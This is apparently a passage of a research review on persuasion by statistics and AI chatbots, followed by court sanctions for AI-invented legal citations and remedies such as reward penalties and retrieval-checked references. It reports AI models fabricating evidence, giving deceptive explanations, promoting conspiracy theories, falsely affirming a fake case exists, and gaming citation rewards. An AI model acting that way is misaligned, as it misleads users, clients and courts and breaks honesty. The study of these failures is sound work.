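The average advantage is modest compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The results for people with degrees in medicine or in mathematics, science and technology could easily be due to chance. People who had read over 100 research reports were no less impressed by the equation than those who had read 10 to 100.

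Eriksson did not test an added sentence without an equation, so some participants may just have given credit for what looked like extra work. People with technical degrees may also differ from the others in ways besides mathematical training, as Eriksson acknowledges. Participants rated the quality of the research, so their ratings do not show that they believed its conclusions more.

The study Eriksson cites that comes closest to a replication is an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), which added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not. In both experiments, the added material failed to impress the people who could evaluate it.

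### Statistics against stories

Writers can try to persuade people with a story about one person instead of a statistic. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. It found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that stories about environmental problems increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on context and was stronger when the message was local.

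Statistics and stories may be about equally persuasive overall. A meta-analysis of 50 studies with 13,113 participants put the difference at a correlation of 0.016, which was not significantly different from zero. Statistics may still be better at changing what people believe. For example, someone might believe that the Alder 200 works because of the 97.3%, then buy it because of a story about a neighbour's tap water. These comparisons do not show how much a statistic adds to a message with no evidence.

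### Conversations full of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults on what makes chatbots persuasive. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in points, between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

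Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible, while others recommended a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective was the information prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points.

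To see why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99), partly because there were only eight prompts to compare.

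The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so the 0.30 points may not be the effect of the claims themselves. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model's arguments clearer or more relevant.

Another of their results suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

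The study also cannot show whether people find statistics more persuasive than facts without figures, because it counts "the policy began in 2010" and "crime fell by 14%" as one claim each.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the fact-checkers, who examined only claims by one version of GPT-4o. A low rating means a claim is probably false, but the model didn't necessarily invent it.

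The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. Changes to training did not always have the same effect, as the table shows.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
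|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025, instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Open-source models with replies chosen by a reward model | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Open-source models trained on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Training on earlier persuasive conversations made the open-source models more accurate and no less persuasive. Greater accuracy therefore does not always make a model less persuasive, although the two often moved in opposite directions.

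To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone optimised everything at once, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The table below compares these with the average. The last two rows are approximate because they come from multiplying the number of claims by the shares.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
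| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 | 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |

People in the most persuasive conversations saw about seven times as many false claims, but also more than three times as many accurate ones. The increase in false claims came more from the larger number of claims than from the drop in accuracy. If the share of inaccurate claims had stayed at 16%, these conversations would still have averaged about 3.5 false claims each.

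### Telling a model to make things up

False claims were more common in the most persuasive conversations, but they may not have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

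They also compared all the conditions in their experiments, adjusting for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

Both results support the view that people are persuaded by the number of facts they are given, and that models reach higher numbers partly by inventing facts. Suppose a model can reliably produce six facts in favour of a policy but is prompted to give twenty. The other fourteen will be less reliable, so more of them will be wrong. If people can't tell which ones are wrong, a false claim will persuade them about as much as a true one. Persuasion and error then both increase with the number of claims, even though false claims are no more convincing than true ones.

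The fabrication test was too weak to show whether false claims persuade more than true ones, because the instruction barely changed how much of the information was false. It raised the false share by 2.51 percentage points, or about one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. The reported *p*-value of 0.157 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.7 points of persuasion to a gain of about 0.3, so the instruction did little or nothing to increase persuasion overall. But a gain of 0.3 points from a quarter of a false claim would be more than one point per false claim, well above the 0.30 points for claims in general, so false claims could still be more persuasive than true ones.

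The comparison across conditions has a similar weakness. Conditions with more claims also tended to have more false claims, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues had models write arguments using several strategies. The most persuasive strategy allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources, which seemed to show that deception helps. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and participants read a single written argument instead of having a conversation. It also leaves the same question open, because a model free to invent evidence may offer more of it or choose evidence that fits the argument better.

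### False explanations of the news

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared true and false explanations. In an experiment, 589 US participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label of true or false for each headline, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Deceptive feedback gave the wrong label and, for those shown reasons, a reason supporting that label.

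A wrong label from the AI alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects, so the label accounted for most of the change in belief.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the method may favour deceptive explanations because it measures how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings leaned the correct way, deceptive explanations could produce larger changes without being more convincing.

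Readers did notice some bad reasoning. An explanation is logically invalid if its conclusion would not follow even if everything it said were true. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant. Danry and colleagues conclude that logical validity matters only for false headlines, but the two differences are too similar to support that.

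A reader can spot a gap in logic from the text alone, but usually has to search other sources to catch an invented fact. The experiment did not test invented facts or statistics separately. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading level, but the reasons they gave differed in many other ways.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The best evidence that freedom to invent can make a model more persuasive comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. In the third experiment, the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the other three, the prompt allowed it to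 invent evidence.

One participant was 49% sure that the government was using chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supported this with fabricated evidence, the participant was 99% sure. Average changes were much smaller, as the table shows.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
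| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Models that could invent evidence were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false, so being able to recognise a false argument did little to protect people on average. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after a debunking conversation, compared with 7% after one that promoted the theory.

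Requiring the model to be truthful reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by well over half, but left its power to debunk them about the same. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points, which explains part of the reduction.

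When the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o without the truth requirement. Quantity alone can't easily explain this, because the model wrote about the same number of words and the average number of checkable claims relevant to the theory barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. (These averages include the conversations in which it argued against the theory.) Invention may therefore supply claims that fit the argument better, as well as more claims. For example, an invented leaked document supports a conspiracy theory better than the fact that governments keep secrets.

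This could also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found no benefit from fabrication. Most political issues have plenty of real evidence on both sides, so a model loses little persuasiveness by telling the truth. A false conspiracy theory has much less real evidence in its favour. If so, fabricated support will add most to verdicts that have little genuine support, although being false does not itself make the support more convincing.

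The evidence is inconclusive. Costello and colleagues ran the truthful condition as a separate experiment and labeled its results exploratory. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average. The instruction to use only truthful arguments may also have made the model more hesitant. None of these experiments gave people arguments with the same number of equally relevant claims and varied only whether the claims were true, which would be a cleaner test.

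Among the newer models, there is no simple relationship between how often a model makes false claims and how much it persuades people. Of the three in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims when promoting theories but changed people's beliefs the most. The models also differ in many other ways, including how well they argue. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. When it was supposed to be promoting a theory, only 3.6% of its claims were false, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

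Changes in belief did not always change what people said they would do. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by only 8 to 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible.

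The effects were also reversible. After each conversation that promoted a theory, GPT-4o corrected the false claims in another session, and in the first two experiments people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They received this correction immediately, which would rarely happen outside an experiment.

Correcting false claims may do less against an argument made mostly of true ones, because a reader could check each claim, find almost nothing wrong, and still come away believing something false. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate, even when it was free to lie. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context.

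## Sanctions when invented citations reach courts and clients

Most people have no particular reason to look up the references in a chatbot's answer, but opposing lawyers in a lawsuit do, because they can use a nonexistent case against the side that cited it. Judges look cases up too, and their decisions sometimes describe in detail what a lawyer asked a model, what the model invented, and what the lawyer did when somebody objected.

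### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine".

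Judge Castel's June 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* quotes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. The first told it to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the statute of limitations. ChatGPT described the law in general terms and reached the conclusion Schwartz wanted, but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and "the chatbot complied by making them up". ChatGPT had therefore reached its conclusion before it invented cases to support it, which it did when Schwartz asked for them. Naboulsi's post-trained models likewise invented citations about twice as often when the prompt asked for citations.

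Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. Neither man withdrew the filing. When Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

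One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, names three real appeals court judges, although one sat on a different court. Its docket number and page reference belong to other cases. The text starts as a claim about a man's death and turns into a complaint by a man whom an airline refused to let board. It also relies on several other cases that do not exist. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought that reading its opening passages would have been enough to expose it.

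Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. In his first affidavit, he suggested that such assurances had misled him. In a later declaration, he said that he had asked only after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions in May, when Schwartz already suspected that the case was fake. If so, the assurance came too late to explain either filing. He had also searched for *Varghese* himself, without finding it, before at least one of the filings.

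Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but punished the lawyers for signing without checking, for standing by the cases after clear warnings, and for misleading the court, including with LoDuca's false claim that he was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

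The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the error.

### Why the tool's error is no defence

Lawyers in US federal courts sign their filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Judge Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

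The rule applies to what the signer did before filing. A lawyer who never opens a cited case has made no inquiry into it, whether the citation came from ChatGPT, a colleague or an expensive database. A lawyer who blames the tool still has to explain why nobody removed the case from the draft. The duty also continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

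Lawyers who sign a filing cannot pass the duty to check its citations to somebody else. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) wrote that counsel could not meet Delaware's version of Rule 11 by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had broken the federal rule by signing filings with invented and misrepresented authorities, although it released one of them from further sanctions. Some courts state the duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

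Courts differ on how much fault they require, so the same invented case can lead to a penalty in one court and only a warning in another. In Castel's circuit, a judge who raises the matter himself, as Castel did, must find bad faith. When the opposing side asks for sanctions there, an unreasonable mistake is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. In the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware's federal courts, negligence is enough.

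### Counting the cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Most of the decisions in his public database, described in *AI Hallucination Cases*, involve fake citations. He leaves out accusations that no court has endorsed, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call, and he does not try to count every fake citation in court filings.

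The database listed 87 decisions on 18 May 2025, according to *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). By the end of that year it had about 712, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 in the version updated on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68%) came from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest count of 2,334.

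Vaquill downloaded the October data and sorted the US entries by who had filed the invented material.

| US entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' entries that record a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' entries that record a sum above $1 | 158 |
| Median of those sums | $3,000 |

About 59% of the US entries involve people without lawyers. The database does not record how many filings each group made, so this share does not show that they are more likely than lawyers to file invented cases. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

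Britain has far fewer recorded cases. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 in October 2026, including cases where AI use is only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The gap is partly due to access to records. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Even so, according to *The Volokh Conspiracy*, many US cases are probably missing, since many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database.

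Not every entry in Charlotin's list records a punishment. Of 50 entries for 9 to 23 January 2026, 20 record only a warning, nine record no outcome, and five record a fine or an order to pay costs. The others range from an order to explain the error to a referral to the body that disciplines lawyers.

The database also does not reliably show which AI tools cause the most trouble. For about four fifths of the entries on US lawyers, it lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About half of the 117 entries that name a tool mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but ChatGPT has more users than its competitors. By Vaquill's count, another 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so paying for a specialised tool does not remove the risk.

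The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Some of the fall may be due to late recording. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so if they cover the whole database, the other 944 of its 2,334 decisions date from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Some 230 older decisions therefore seem to have reached Charlotin late, and a similar delay would make the most recent quarters look too low. The fall from the first quarter to the third is only 19%, so late additions could remove much of it.

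### Real cases, invented holdings

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, most of the problems in the plaintiffs' January 2026 brief involved material falsely attributed to real cases. Will's order describes fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The day after the defendants pointed them out, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the result and filed a correction.

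The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will found that the idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks made the remaining errors harder to find, because a reader can check a quotation with a text search but has to read the decision to discover that it never makes a paraphrased point.

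Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had been testing an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. The firm escaped a penalty because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. By then the plaintiffs had won the fee dispute.

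A similar correction was much more expensive in the Oregon lawsuit *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a coverup. Two orders, in December 2025 and March 2026, brought the total of penalties and the other side's legal fees to about $110,200, the largest sum for any US lawyer in the database. Because the total includes those fees, it partly reflects how much work the invented cases caused.

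### Honesty and the size of the penalty

Judges often say they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest sooner. The table compares five decisions. The details of *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, both from federal appeals courts, come from Vaquill's summaries.

| Decision | How the lawyers responded to the errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Stood by the cases for two months | $5,000 and letters of notice |
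| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–2026) | Deleted the cases, kept the claims | About $110,200 in penalties and fees |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Were not forthcoming, in the court's view | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | Removed quotation marks, later accepted full responsibility | $2,500 |

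These penalties cannot show how much honesty reduces a sanction, because none of the lawyers fully corrected the errors at once, and the number of invented cases, the courts' rules and the expense to the other side all varied. A lawyer who admits errors may still face an inquiry. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*, a patent case in Delaware, Judge Choe-Groves ordered a lawyer to explain in writing why the court should not sanction him, although he had disclosed his AI errors himself.

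Some courts have removed lawyers from cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), which Will cites, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for filing unverified AI citations and called the conduct "recklessness in the extreme". Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. According to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026), a judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed fines totalling $30,000.

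A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a New York lawyer's false citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony, and that the state's highest court fined the lawyer who filed it. The only way to check testimony is to read the trial record, so searching an index of published cases would not have revealed the invention.

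### Experts and consultants

Courts give weight to an expert's opinion partly because they trust how the expert works. Invented references can destroy that trust even if the opinion is sound. This happened in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI). The state submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

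Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting. He said he had left himself notes to add citations, and the model had apparently filled them in. He stood by the points the references were meant to support. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected version, because the false citations had ruined his credibility with the court, so she did not need to decide whether his views on deepfakes were right.

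No opposing lawyer checks the footnotes in a consultant's report. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a review of the system that penalises Australian jobseekers for missing their obligations, for which the government had agreed to pay about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

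The government department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That is possible, but if deleting references left every recommendation unchanged, the recommendations were probably not based on those references. Readers of the original report could not have known that.

KPMG has had a problem similar to Deloitte's. *A major KPMG report on AI...* (Hale, 2026) covers the discovery by GPTZero, the detection company that also examined the NeurIPS papers. GPTZero has a commercial reason to publicise such errors, but this also gives it a reason to check citations.

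### Lawyers' explanations

Many of the lawyers in these decisions say they trusted someone else to check the citations. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT. The lawyer in *Leiske* left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In another Delaware case, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two others had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. When a chatbot supplies the citation, perhaps nobody has read the case, though each person can reasonably expect that someone before them did.

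A trusted brand can have the same effect. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw. According to Vaquill's summary, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool. But in *Gharavi v. Google*, where a lawyer had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, a California court found an innocent mistake and denied sanctions, according to Charlotin's entry.

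Some people may cite invented cases without setting out to use AI. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited one to the High Court in 2026. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the *Guardian* understood the case came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

These accounts are weak evidence of what went wrong, because people gave them to avoid or reduce a penalty. Schwartz claimed that, until the court threatened sanctions, he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, but Castel did not believe him. Vaquill describes the suspension of a Colorado lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that a government lawyer had knowingly misled a court. The lawyer had said he filed a draft by mistake and did not mention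 that the false quotations came from AI.

Ignorance of the risk was a believable explanation in early 2023, but it is much less believable for the lawyer in *Leiske*, who led AI training at his firm. Will decided that ordering him to take more training would be redundant. A more likely explanation is that checking is tedious and usually finds nothing. If a tool invents one citation in 50, a lawyer who checks ten has an 82% chance of finding no fakes, and may decide that the tool is safe. But a brief with 30 citations from that tool has a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were most easily misled by an assistant that had been right until then.

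The same records limit research on the lawyers. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published an analysis of US lawyers in Charlotin's database that leaves out people representing themselves. Its author warns that the sample went out of date almost immediately. Such a study can describe the lawyers who were caught, but to learn what makes a lawyer likely to file invented cases, researchers would also need to study lawyers who used the same tools and found the fakes before filing.

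### What the cases can show about trust

The decisions show that trained professionals rely on invented references even when their income and reputation are at stake. They show less about how much those professionals believed the references. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, could not find it, and still put it before the court. He could have done so because he trusted ChatGPT more than his own search or because, as Castel concluded, he avoided finding out whether the case was real.

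The number of recorded decisions does not measure how often invented citations reach courts. It depends on how many filings involve AI, how many of those contain something invented, and how many of the inventions a court notices and writes about. If twice as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to cite a fake case, the count would stay the same. A rise in the count could also mean that judges were looking harder.

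The largest gap in the evidence is whether invented cases persuade judges. Nearly every decision in the database is there because somebody noticed that a citation was fake. A ruling that relied on a fake citation would appear only if somebody discovered the error later. A few of the US entries that Vaquill counted concern judges' own use of AI, so judges are not immune.

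## Ways to prevent, detect and check invented support

A court can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case only after the lawyer has submitted it, but developers and readers can act earlier. They can change what a model learns to write or where its references and numbers come from, or check them before relying on them. Most remedies deal with references that do not exist, and few deal with real sources that do not support a claim or with statistics that have no source to look up.

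### Rewards and written rules

When a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, guessing raises a model's expected score, so the obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers more. The *TruthRL* experiments showed that such a reward can preserve abstention, while *KARL* showed that a badly set one makes a model abstain too often to learn.

References are harder to score than short factual answers because there is no answer key. The developer needs a program that decides whether each reference is genuine, and the program will miss some that are not. Suppose a reference that passes the check earns 1 point and one that fails costs *c* points. If the checker catches a share *d* of invented references, an invented reference earns on average

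(1 − *d*) − *c* × *d*.

Inventing references therefore gets a higher reward on average than leaving them out, unless *c* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. The table applies this formula to detection rates from *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). The penalties are illustrative, since nobody trained a model with them.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Penalty needed to make inventing unprofitable |
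|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 0.1 |

A very high penalty would also fall on genuine references that the checker wrongly rejects. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 15.4% of genuine references. Many checkers are also more likely to reject papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main test and 75.9% in a set from 2024 and 2025. A reward based on such a checker would teach a model to avoid citing recent work. Training would also push the model towards faults the checker misses, so the detection rates in the table would probably fall.

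If a model is rewarded only for citing sources that exist, it can cite real papers that have little to do with the claim and still earn the reward. Preventing this requires also checking whether the text supports the claim, and that check is much less reliable. GPT-5, for example, accepted a page about Atlantic City casinos as support for a point about reading statements in context.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should admit when it does not know something and convey no more confidence than it has. Both rules would favour abstaining over inventing a reference. But they are aims, and recent models from both companies still guessed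 on at least half of the questions they failed to answer correctly in the AA-Omniscience test.

### Looking references up

A model with access to search can still write its references from memory. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, explains how academic search tools can rule this out:

1. The software retrieves records of real papers from an index and gives each one a label, such as R1 or R2.
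2. The model writes an answer and puts these labels after its claims.
3. Ordinary code, not the model, compares each label with the list of retrieved records. If a label is not on the list, the model has to try again.
4. Once all the labels match, the code inserts the links and reference details.

The tools differ in detail, and their makers do not always publish how they work. Tay ran 100 references through an automatic checker, 50 each from two of the tools, Consensus and Undermind. The checker matched 93, of which 14 had small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faults such as a missing DOI or an altered title. With no invented references in a sample of 100, the true rate of invention could still be up to about 3%, but that is far below the rates for models working from memory.

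The code in this design will accept a fake paper if one gets into the index. The model can also retrieve a real paper and misreport its contents, and comparing labels will not detect this.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested ways to get the reference for a paper a researcher already has in mind. Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and compared three setups. In the first, the model searched DBLP, the computer science index, and wrote out each reference itself. In the second, it only chose the DBLP record, and software copied the reference straight into a file, so the model could not alter it. In the third, it had ordinary web search without DBLP. The table gives averages over three runs.

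| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model sometimes replaced unfamiliar details with likelier ones, such as changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad", and made up page numbers it could not find. Copying removed such errors but did not stop the model from choosing the wrong paper, which happened in about one case in six. An accurately copied reference to the wrong paper is harder to notice than a garbled one. Szeider expects the model to choose the wrong paper less often when it can ask the user which one they meant.

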